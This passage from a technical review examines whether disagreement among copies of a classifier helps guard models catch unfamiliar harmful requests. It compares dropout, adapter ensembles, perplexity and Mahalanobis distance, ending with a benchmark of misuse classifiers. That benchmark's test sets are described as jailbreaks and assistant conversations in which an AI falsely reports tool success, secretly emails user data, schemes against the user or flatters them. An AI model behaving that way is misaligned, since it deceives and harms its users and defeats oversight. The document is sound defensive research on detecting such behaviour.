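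Suppose the model gives the ambiguous English letter a 0.5 probability of harm. At a temperature of 1, about five of the ten verdicts will be "unsafe". If the bank treats each verdict as a pass with a probability of 0 or 1, an even split has a predictive entropy of 1 bit and no entropy within the passes, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum possible. But the probability behind every verdict was 0.5, so the correct mutual information is 0. A model that recognised the letter's ambiguity would produce the same even split, so the split is not evidence of epistemic uncertainty.

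| Source of the verdicts | Probabilities behind them | Sampled verdicts | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 0.5 every time | About half "unsafe" | 0 |
| Four adapters that agree | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | About half "unsafe" | 0 |
| Four adapters that disagree | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | About half "unsafe" | 0.71 |

Counting verdicts can't tell these cases apart. A disagreement detector therefore has to record the probability from each pass and not just the verdict.

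The split also depends on the temperature, a setting that has no connection to the training data. A model that gives a message a 0.08 probability of harm will write "unsafe" 8% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 3% at 0.7 and 23% at 2. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures uncertainty in the wording of answers separately from uncertainty in the model's knowledge. It uses five samples from one model for the first and five adapters trained from different random starts for the second.

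When a model reasons at length before giving a verdict, ten runs may produce ten different arguments and ten different probabilities. The spread in those probabilities then shows how much the verdict depends on the course of the reasoning. That may be useful to know, but all ten runs still use the same set of weights.

### Mutual information between successive answers

One fixed model can provide some evidence of epistemic uncertainty if the prompt changes in the right way. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) asked a model a question, then asked it again with an answer added to the prompt. If several answers are correct, adding one should not make the model much less likely to give the others. If the model knows little about the subject, it tends to repeat the answer it was given.

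Their examples used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. When asked for the capital of the UK, the model initially gave "London" a probability of nearly 100%, and still gave it about 96% after the prompt had repeated "Paris" 100 times. When asked for the national instrument of Ireland, it initially gave the harp a probability of 94%, but this fell almost to zero after the prompt had repeated "Uilleann pipes" several times.

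Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues turn this into a score by computing the mutual information between successive answers. They prove this score is a lower bound on how far the model's distribution of answers lies from the truth, provided that correct answers don't depend on the earlier answers in the prompt. On trivia questions that mostly had one right answer, the score detected errors about as well as an entropy-based method. It did better than that method when they mixed in questions with many right answers, such as naming a type of some object. On the questions where the model's answers varied most, the entropy-based method almost always withheld the model's answer, even though it was usually correct.

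For a yes/no classifier, the calculation takes three passes. Suppose the bank's model gives the ambiguous letter a probability of 0.5, and still gives 0.5 whether the prompt suggests "safe" or "unsafe" as an earlier answer. The mutual information is then 0. If the probability instead moves to 0.95 after "unsafe" and 0.05 after "safe", the mutual information is 0.71. The four disagreeing adapters in the table have the same score, but theirs measures how much information a label would give about which adapter is right, while this one measures how much information one of the model's answers gives about its next. The experiments covered only factual questions. In a misuse classifier, the text under review might contain suggested verdicts, which would interfere with the measurement.

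### Why copies of one model tend to agree

Because adapters share a pretrained model, repeated passes take less compute, but the adapters also make many of the same errors. If the pretraining text contained little Swahili, every adapter receives the same poor representation of a Swahili message.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found early signs of this problem in reward models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Each member of their ensembles began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned each member's whole network on its own bootstrap sample of human judgements about summaries. When they used disagreement between members to choose 4,096 comparisons to learn from, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

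That failure could have had other causes, such as a dataset in which every example was about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore built an artificial version of the task in which they knew the correct probability for every comparison, and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, but they did not pretrain several models separately to test this.

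Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much shared training reduces disagreement. They compared small language models that shared the first part of training and then continued separately with models trained separately from the start. Models that branched halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than the fully separate ones. From a fitted curve, they estimate a reduction of about 82% for models that branch with only a tenth of the training left.

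Adapters produced even less disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training, and these disagreed a quarter to half as much as models that continued from the same checkpoint with all their weights free to change. Those models keep about 30% of the original disagreement according to the fitted curve, so the adapters would keep roughly 8–15%. These figures come from predicting the next piece of text in ordinary web pages, so disagreement between classifiers on unfamiliar requests may shrink by a different amount.

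The loss would matter less if it affected all messages equally, because the bank could lower its threshold to compensate. But a lower threshold would not reveal errors that every member shares, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty. This part includes anything that models of a given size cannot represent, so even separately pretrained models can share it.

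Size also affects disagreement. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) averaged 24 image classifiers in groups and used mutual information to measure the disagreement between the groups. As the groups grew, their averages converged and the mutual information fell towards zero, even on kinds of pictures absent from training. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over many units. In support, Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network and found that they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch acknowledges that this result does not prove the explanation.

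Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a slower decline in language models, with disagreement falling by about 17–37% for each tenfold increase in size. By their central estimate, the errors that disagreement misses shrink faster than that. If so, disagreement would reveal a growing share of larger models' errors, even as disagreement scores fall. The estimate depends on how much of language is inherently unpredictable, which nobody knows precisely.

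Models with a common origin can disagree substantially. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same foundation model and data, and found that their scores for the same reply had an average variance above 4. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a median variance above 3.81 for ten reward models with a common base. Raw variance overstates the disagreement, because reward scores have no fixed zero and one model may simply score every reply higher than another does. The 2024 paper therefore also compares the score differences between preferred and rejected replies, which cancels out such shifts. Both results are consistent with Gleave and Irving's, since models can disagree substantially without disagreeing most where they are wrong.

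### What recent work on adapters has changed

*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reported that adapter ensembles beat ensembles of separate networks in accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on many tasks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that such favourable comparisons can depend on the baseline. If the separate networks are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, the comparison doesn't measure the diversity that both kinds of ensemble have already lost.

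In Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark, Bayesian adapters helped most when there were few training examples, and as the training set grew, all of them converged on an ordinary adapter's results. When medical images were very noisy, ordinary adapters remained confident about their mistakes, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace showed much more uncertainty. But temperature scaling, which adjusts an ordinary adapter's confidence with one number, was competitive on that test and on calibration for familiar questions. It gives only one probability per message, though, so it can't replace a disagreement detector.

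A fixed rescaling may also work well only on data similar to the data used to choose it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared its own method, which learns the distribution during fine-tuning, with a Laplace approximation applied afterwards. Laplace was better calibrated on familiar questions and small shifts, while the new method was better in three of four subject areas further from the training data.

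Other work tries to restore the missing disagreement. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (Dold, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) connects adapters by a curve on which every point is a working adapter, then draws passes from the whole curve. Adding a training term that rewards different answers from distant points on the curve raised the mutual information without reducing performance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a similar reward on their small models and found it pointless, because the extra disagreement came mainly from making each member worse.

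The two experiments differ in scale and in what they trained, so both results may hold. But Dold and colleagues report mutual information averaged over ordinary test questions. For a misuse detector, more disagreement on ordinary questions is a drawback, and disagreement is a useful signal only if it rises further on unfamiliar ones.

### The cost in passes

If the whole network changes each time, T passes cost T times as much computing as one. When only the final layers change, the earlier layers need to run just once because their output is the same for every pass. If the changing layers account for a fraction f of the work, the total cost is

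1 + f(T − 1)

In a network of 32 equal layers with dropout in the last two, f is 1/16, so ten passes take about 1.6 times as much compute as one. If only a small output layer changes, the extra compute is negligible. *POETS* (2026) puts an ensemble of adapters on the last layer and reports little overhead. It also found that increasing the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 made them more diverse, as did bootstrapping their data.

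Sharing layers saves work, but it can cause the method to miss unfamiliar requests. If the shared layers represent the Swahili fraud request and a harmless English greeting almost identically, every version of the final layer receives nearly the same input for both, so the fraud request will produce no more disagreement than the greeting.

The table gives typical costs, where 1 is an ordinary classifier.

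| Method | Training | Memory | Computing, 5 passes | Computing, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout the network | 1 run | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Dropout in the last 2 of 32 layers | 1 run | 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 full run per member | 5 or 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Ensemble of adapters in all layers | 1 small run per member | About 1 | 5 | 10 |
| BLoB, TFB or ScalaBL in all layers | 1 small run | About 1 | 5 | 10 |
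| Several output layers on one network | 1 very small run per member | About 1 | Just over 1 | Just over 1 |
| Rewording the message | None | 1 | 5, plus the rewording | 10, plus the rewording |

The bank's separate run without randomness adds one more pass when randomness changes the whole network, but almost no computation when it changes only the final layers. The table omits Laplace adapters because they don't repeat the whole network, but Samplawski and colleagues found that the adapters' memory use grew steeply with model size. *BaLoRA* (2026) arranges its randomness so that the average prediction needs only one ordinary pass, but a disagreement score also requires the spread. Prior Networks learn to output a distribution over probabilities in a single pass, but they need special training.

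Repeated passes take more computation than a single pass, but Gal and Ghahramani note that they can run in parallel, which takes about as long as one pass if there is enough hardware. Samplawski and colleagues ran theirs one after another, which kept memory use low but made every sampling method much slower than an ordinary adapter.

An operator could also save computing by repeating the passes only for messages whose first score is close to the blocking threshold, but that would defeat much of the purpose. The Swahili fraud request scored 0.08, so it would not get a second pass.

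## Does disagreement rise on unfamiliar inputs?

In tests, mainly with image classifiers, disagreement usually rises on unfamiliar inputs, but it stays low on some that look nothing like the training data. Other scores that take less compute often detect unfamiliar inputs about as well.

### Blended digits and confident nonsense

In 2018, Smith and Gal blended pairs of different handwritten digits in two ways and gave the blends to a dropout network that reads digits. Averaging the pixels produces one faint digit on top of another, which doesn't look like real handwriting. The other method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Averaging the lists for two digits and rebuilding a picture from the result produces a plausible digit that may be ambiguous, such as one halfway between a 1 and a 7.

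Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the digit was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant as one plausible digit turned into another, but peaked partway through the pixel blends, where the pictures looked least like real digits. Smith and Gal found the same contrast in halfway blends of 3,000 randomly chosen digits. The bank's detector relies on this difference between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs.

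A second experiment was less encouraging. This time the autoencoder compressed each picture to two numbers, which gave it a position on a flat map. Smith and Gal rebuilt a picture from each point on the map and measured the dropout network's mutual information there. Mutual information was sensible near the real digits, but the map had holes further out, where the rebuilt pictures were nonsense and the passes still agreed on a confident answer. The network classified one such picture as a 2. In other regions far from the data, predictive entropy was high and mutual information was low, so entropy would have flagged pictures that disagreement missed.

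Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout, which varies a single trained network and so explores only solutions close to it. When they trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled all their passes, some of the holes disappeared. They judged this by looking at the map and did not measure a detection rate.

### Altered photographs of cats and dogs

The 2018 paper was mainly about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, though a person would barely notice the change. Smith and Gal suspected that the alterations push an image away from the range of natural images, in which case disagreement should rise.

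They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, using a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its last layer, put dropout just before the new one, and made 20 passes on each picture. The detector had to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones, some of which had random noise added. The table gives the AUROC of each score, with ranges covering two strengths of alteration.

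| Attack | Pictures whose label changed | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90–92% | 0.07 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 91–92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Single-step | 55–56% | 0.43–0.48 | 0.53–0.56 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that an altered picture had higher entropy than an ordinary one only 5% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. One reason is that an iterative attack repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise the probability of the wrong label, so the network ends up very confident. The other is that many of the ordinary photographs seem to have been ambiguous to the network, which gave them high entropy.

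Mutual information can still be higher for an altered photograph than for an ordinary one when predictive entropy is lower. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five passes put the probability that an ordinary photograph shows a cat at 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69, and the probability for an altered photograph at 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98. The ordinary photograph has much higher predictive entropy, 0.88 bits against 0.19. But its passes agree closely, so its mutual information is only about 0.001 bits, compared with 0.024 for the altered photograph.

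A detector that flagged low entropy instead of high entropy would have had an AUROC of about 0.95 against the iterative attacks, but only because those attacks made the network more confident than it is on ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew about the detector could avoid this by stopping the attack sooner.

Mutual information barely detected the single-step attack, which changes the picture once. Smith and Gal suspected that this was linked to the attack's low success rate. But when they counted only the pictures whose label had changed, the AUROC was still 0.49 to 0.50, which is chance level.

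Schweighofer and colleagues later found a similar split between the two kinds of attack, using ensembles of ten networks. Epistemic measures such as mutual information did worse than predictive entropy against a single-step attack, but did best against an iterative one. The set-up favours disagreement because the attack targeted only one of the ten networks, and a picture that changes that network's label but not the others' almost always produces disagreement. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results from an attack on the ensemble's average, because adversarial examples often work on several similar networks, but they did not test this.

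### Mutual information against predictive entropy

Most unfamiliar inputs come from people who want something the developers did not anticipate, not from adversaries. Experiments with pictures unrelated to the training data are a closer match for these inputs, and in those experiments predictive entropy has often done better than mutual information.

Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles on four datasets of small images and tested them on 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. An epistemic measure came first in only one pairing. Predictive entropy and a close relative that also measures total uncertainty scored best on average across all 16. With Monte Carlo dropout instead of ensembles, the epistemic measures still did worse than most of the others. These results contradict the usual advice to subtract the ambiguity and keep the disagreement, which is what epistemic measures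 do.

The result may partly reflect the datasets, which Schweighofer and colleagues suggest contain little noise. If almost every familiar picture clearly shows one thing, ambiguity causes few false alarms, and subtracting it mostly removes useful signal. Familiar requests to a misuse classifier are often ambiguous, like the bank's sample letter, so entropy would probably do worse in misuse detection.

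Ambiguity can make classifiers uncertain even about familiar inputs, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could correctly take more than one label. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were more uncertain about these photographs than about others. When the familiar set consisted only of such photographs, scores based on a single pass barely separated them from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. The experiment did not include mutual information, the score designed for this problem.

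Disagreement also did better when the change was moderate. Schweighofer and colleagues corrupted familiar test pictures in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. In the ensembles, epistemic measures detected corrupted pictures better than total uncertainty did at the middle levels, and equally well at the highest. With dropout, the best measures of each kind performed about equally except at the highest severity. The advantage therefore seems to depend on having separately trained networks.

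*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* compared mutual information with the equivalent epistemic measures for squared error and for the loss that counts only wrong labels. Mutual information was the best of the three at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the measure based on wrong labels was the best at choosing examples for active learning. An operator who uses one score both to find unfamiliar requests and to decide what to label next may therefore get worse results on one of those tasks.

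*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on a larger scale, using ImageNet, with pictures of textures and of plants and animals as the unfamiliar inputs. Here too, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The single network was highly competitive at choosing which familiar pictures to leave unclassified because the answer was likely to be wrong. Extra networks therefore seem to help more with unfamiliar inputs than with ordinary mistakes. Two evidential methods, which need only a single pass, as Prior Networks do, were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar pictures, so that way of avoiding repeated passes looks unpromising.

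### Disagreement against distance

A more direct way to find inputs unlike the training data is to measure their distance from it. A feature-distance method runs the classifier once, records the numbers produced by one of its inner layers, called features, and compares them with the features of the training examples. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the input is from its closest training examples. Mahalanobis distance measures how far it is from the average of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

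*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared a dropout network with an ensemble on classifying small photographs into ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, objects from 50 other classes, and random noise. The dropout score was the mutual information over 20 passes, and the ensemble score was the variance of five networks' predictions. The table gives the AUROCs.

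| Method | House numbers | Other objects | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from one pass | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Ensemble, variance | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's combined method | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

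Twenty dropout passes raised the average AUROC by only 0.006 over one ordinary pass. Even that small gain may not come from the disagreement, because the dropout network was also more accurate on familiar pictures, at 93% compared with 87% for the ordinary network.

The most surprising result is that both disagreement methods did slightly worse on random noise than the confidence of a single pass, even though noise resembles the training photographs less than anything else in the test. Nearest-neighbour distance was almost perfect on noise, but disagreement beat it on house numbers, and the ensemble also beat it on the other objects. Plain Mahalanobis distance was poor throughout.

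Ray's own method combines features from an early layer and a late one, calculates a Mahalanobis distance, and passes it with two other scores to a small network trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs. That training used noise and a separate batch of house numbers, so two of the three tests covered kinds of input already used in training. The third test, on other objects, is a fairer comparison, and the method scored 0.908 on it against 0.878 for the ensemble. A variant trained with noise but no house numbers still scored 0.922 on house numbers, which suggests that the method can also recognise kinds of unfamiliar input that were not in its training.

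The early layer seems to matter, since a variant of Ray's method without it did worse on average. In older work, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also found that the best layer for separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures was always an early one. They argue that late layers keep what distinguishes the known classes but lose more general information about what the training pictures have in common. Ray, like Smith and Gal, applied dropout in the last layer, where it acts only on those late features.

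With a distance score, the bank would need one pass instead of five. The score would also be a different kind of evidence, since it can be high even when every pass agrees.

### Results on text classifiers

There is less evidence on ordinary text classifiers, and it is weaker. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With dropout, the AUROC was 0.62 for reviews of other things, such as products on Amazon, and 0.76 for text less similar to film reviews. The paper's best method, which builds an ensemble by removing different parts of one network, raised the AUROC for reviews of other things to 0.71.

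*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports an overall AUROC of 0.72 for dropout on the same task and 0.75 for an ensemble. The dropout figures in the two papers are identical, so they almost certainly come from one experiment. The ensemble was limited to three output layers on a single fine-tuned copy of BERT. Its members shared the rest of the model, which tends to make them agree.

These figures are based on the confidence of the averaged prediction, which doesn't directly measure disagreement. For a two-way classifier, ranking inputs by that confidence is the same as ranking them by predictive entropy. Mutual information might have done better or worse.

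Li and colleagues report weaker results for a text classifier that makes only one pass. They trained the language model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was 96% accurate on familiar examples. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar examples counted as familiar, which means that a score with no information would also count 95% of unfamiliar examples as familiar. Under the four scores they tried, all based on the classifier's outputs, 83% to 88% of unfamiliar examples adapted from questions about Wikipedia counted as familiar, as did at least 95% of those built from image captions.

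Low scores on these tests are not always a fault. The image captions and product reviews pose the same task as the training examples, so a classifier that has learned the task well may handle them correctly. Li and colleagues distinguish a change of style, where the known labels still apply, from a change of content, where none of them do. A change of style should not affect a good classifier. If the bank's customers start writing in a chattier style and the classifier still labels their messages correctly, the passes should agree, and sending those messages to review would waste a reviewer's time.

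### What training leaves undetermined

Repeated passes disagree about an input when the training examples, network design and training procedure together do not determine how it is classified. These factors can still determine the classification of an input very unlike the training data, so the passes may agree on it.

Suppose the bank's classifier only counts English fraud words. Thousands of harmless English training messages contain none, so training sets the probability for a count of zero at 0.03. The Swahili fraud request also has a count of zero, so five separately trained copies all return 0.03 and show no disagreement.

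Now suppose the developer adds a second feature, the share of words that are missing from an English dictionary. This share is 0 for every training message, so training leaves the feature's weight at its random starting value in each copy. If those values are −3, −1, 0, 2 and 4, the five copies give the Swahili request probabilities of about 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.62. The mutual information is 0.27 bits, well above the bank's review threshold of 0.10, although neither the message nor the training data has changed.

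The developer could accidentally undo this by using weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks any weight the examples do not constrain. Enough weight decay would bring the second weight close to 0 in all five copies, and they would again agree on 0.03. The message would be equally far from the training data in all three cases.

Disagreement can even fall as inputs move further from the training data. A classifier computes a raw score and converts it to a probability, and in many networks that score keeps growing as an input moves away from the data in a given direction. Suppose the score grows by 1 per step in one copy and by 2 in another. After one step, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88. After ten steps, both are above 0.9999, so there is almost no disagreement. Far from the data, the copies still disagree only if their scores move in opposite directions. Abdelzad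 and colleagues cite Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, who showed in 2018 that classifiers of the usual kind inevitably have high confidence on inputs far from their training data. This may partly explain the holes in Smith and Gal's map.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity as different questions

Li and colleagues consider these failures predictable because they regard uncertainty about labels and unfamiliarity as separate questions. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. The problem persists in larger models. Across 14 image classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

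Those results concern single-pass scores, but Li and colleagues extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a model's parameters. They argue that this uncertainty disappears as the familiar data grow without limit, while unfamiliar inputs still exist, so it cannot be a measure of them. They trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a larger network. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse and approached that of an ordinary layer with no uncertainty about its parameters. This pattern is worrying for a company that retrains its classifier on ever more traffic.

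But the argument works only if enough familiar data will settle every parameter. That is plausible for a single layer with three outputs, because nearly all of its few parameters affect familiar pictures. As Young's example showed, it is false when the familiar data has no bearing on a parameter, such as the word-counting classifier's weight on missing words. A large network can have many directions that the data leaves undetermined, and separately trained copies may continue to differ along them. The ensemble in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark still had a clear advantage after training on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures. More data therefore doesn't necessarily remove the signal, but it could, so it is important to measure the detector again after each retraining.

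Another reply is that an indirect measure can still be useful, especially when the direct ones also have flaws. Feature distance fails Li and colleagues' tests too. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar pictures. The best features for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Models that learn to generate pictures like the training data also failed on some sets.

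One could also argue that uncertainty about the label is what matters for misuse detection, since the bank does not need to review a message merely because it is strange. If every reasonable way of generalizing from the training data classifies the message as harmless, a reviewer will probably agree. But the copies may not cover every reasonable way, and they may all make the same mistake about a fraud request.

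Li and colleagues consider an extra label for inputs outside the known classes to be the most natural remedy. This works only when the examples used to train that label resemble the inputs that appear later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Similarly, a bank that trained the extra label on examples in French and Hindi might recognise Swahili as unfamiliar but still miss an English fraud request in an unusual format.

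## Does disagreement help misuse classifiers catch new kinds of request?

In the most careful test on language models, five copies of a classifier caught no more new kinds of failure on average than one copy. Detectors that look for text unlike the training data caught more, especially among disguised harmful requests. However, the single detector that helped most when added to the classifier also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

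### A classifier with known gaps

Misuse classifiers are hard to test on unfamiliar requests because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Companies train their guard models on huge collections of safety examples, and a failure that is new to one version may be in the training data for the next. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on a narrow set of conversations, leaving out several known kinds of failure, and then testing the classifiers on those failures. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

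The training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public dataset. A language model wrote replies with a specified degree of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful each reply was. Those scores determined whether each conversation was labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues then used adapters to fine-tune general language models on the labelled conversations. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

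Seven test sets cover the failures they left out. Four have unfamiliar prompts. One of these contains 583 jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. In two others the assistant misuses software tools, by claiming that a failed call succeeded or by secretly making a call the user never asked for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger. The fourth contains code with security holes. The remaining three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies, in which the assistant schemes against the user, flatters them absurdly or tries to control what they do.

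Only the jailbreak set tests the case that matters most for the bank, a person asking for harmful help in a new way. The other six sets mainly cover an assistant behaving badly, so the average across all seven measures something broader.

To check that the training set lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it. The model flagged matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations, depending on the failure, and they attribute most of these to the model's mistakes. They set every method's threshold so that 1% of familiar, harmless conversations exceeded it. At that false-positive rate, a single classifier caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar sets. It caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks and none of the 1,998 examples of insecure code. Feng and colleagues report a higher average,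 38.8%, because they include the familiar unsafe set.

### Five classifiers instead of one

MOOD measures disagreement with an ensemble of five classifiers, each a separate adapter on the same language model. The ensemble's average recall over the eight sets was 37.1%, slightly below the single classifier's 38.8%. It did a little better than the single classifier on jailbreaks, at 48.4%, but clearly worse on scheming, at 28.8% against 37.1%. With Qwen2.5 7B as the base model instead, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 33.5% against 32.0%. Differences this small and inconsistent give little reason to run four more classifiers.

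Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the strong correlation between the five outputs, which made the ensemble behave much like one classifier. One would expect this correlation from adapters that share their pretraining.

The ensemble used the highest of its five members' scores rather than mutual information. The reasoning was that if the members disagree about a strange conversation, at least one of them will probably give it a high score. But the highest score is a poor measure of disagreement. The highest of the bank's five passes on the Swahili message was 0.60, but five passes that all returned 0.60 would have the same highest score and no mutual information. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of harmless conversations, which pushes up the threshold, so the method helps only if the scores of unfamiliar conversations rise by more than those of familiar ones.

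MOOD therefore shows that one way of using an ensemble failed, but not whether the spread of the five scores contained useful information. Feng and colleagues did not report the spread or add it to a separate classifier as they did with their other detectors.

The spread in scores might have helped with the benchmark's 500 harmless Swahili conversations. The ensemble flagged none of them, so all five members must have scored every one below the alarm threshold. The members could still have disagreed, and mutual information might have detected that. But if all five scores were close to zero, the ceiling on mutual information would have kept the disagreement score low too.

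### What the other detectors added

The other three detectors look for unfamiliarity in different ways.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, one token at a time. If the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a second language model on the safe training conversations, so conversations unlike them should have higher perplexity.

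The Mahalanobis distance in MOOD measures how far the classifier's last-layer features at the last token of a conversation are from their average over the safe training conversations.

The last detector is a general instruction-following model with no special safety training. A prompt gives it written rules and asks how certain it is about whether the conversation follows them.

Feng and colleagues multiplied each detector's score by a weight and added it to the classifier's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so that tuning used no unfamiliar examples. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B at the 1% false-positive rate.

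| Method | Average recall, eight unsafe sets | Recall on jailbreaks | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest score of five classifiers | 37.1% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| Classifier + perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier + Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Classifier + perplexity + Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

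Adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 39% to 45%, the paper's headline result. (A second table in the paper gives 44.8% for this combination instead of 45.7%.) On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. This average understates the benefit for misuse detection, because recall on jailbreaks rose by almost 24 percentage points, only two of which came from the ensemble.

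The average also hides some near-total failures. No method caught even 20% of the conversations in either tool-misuse set or in the insecure-code set. Perplexity works poorly here because it is averaged over the whole conversation. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Nearly every token in that conversation is ordinary, so the few odd ones barely raise its perplexity. Absurd flattery is easier to catch because it affects most of the words in a reply.

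The choice of features matters too. When Feng and colleagues took the last-token features from the original language model instead of the fine-tuned classifier, the combination with Mahalanobis distance averaged 39.4% across the eight sets, barely more than the classifier alone. This complicates the finding from image classifiers that early, general features are best for spotting unfamiliar inputs. But they compared only last-layer features, so an earlier layer of the classifier might have done even better.

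### The comparison with a larger classifier

Feng and colleagues also report that adding detectors to a small classifier improved recall more than making the classifier 20 times larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier averaged 29.3% recall across eight sets alone and 36.7% with both detectors, while the 32-billion-parameter classifier averaged 36.0% alone. The last two results are practically equal, so the main finding is the saving in size. The perplexity detector reduces that saving because it requires a second model.

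The finding did not hold for Gemma, the other model family that Feng and colleagues tested. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma classifier reached 34.8% with both detectors, while the 27-billion-parameter one reached 40.4% alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, since they used the same settings for every size. Better training would presumably have widened its lead.

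Another option is to train the classifier on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the original data plus six of the seven kinds of failure, then tested it on the seventh. Recall rose from 46.3% to 61.2% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming. Some of this gain could come from similarities between particular test sets, so they also trained six classifiers on one extra kind of failure each and counted the conversations that at least one of them caught. Together, these six caught 68.6% of jailbreaks, more than the single classifier trained on all six kinds.

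They conclude that varied training data helps with some failures but is not a dependable fix. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the broader classifier. Each of the six has its own 1% false-positive rate, so together they could raise up to six times as many false alarms. Even so, adding the two detectors caught more jailbreaks than either approach, without any new examples of harm.

### Strange requests and harmful ones

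The obvious objection to all these detectors is that an unfamiliar request isn't necessarily harmful. The problem can be serious, as the Swahili column in the table shows. With Mahalanobis distance, the system flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, so the bank would learn little from a flag on a Swahili message beyond the language it was written in.

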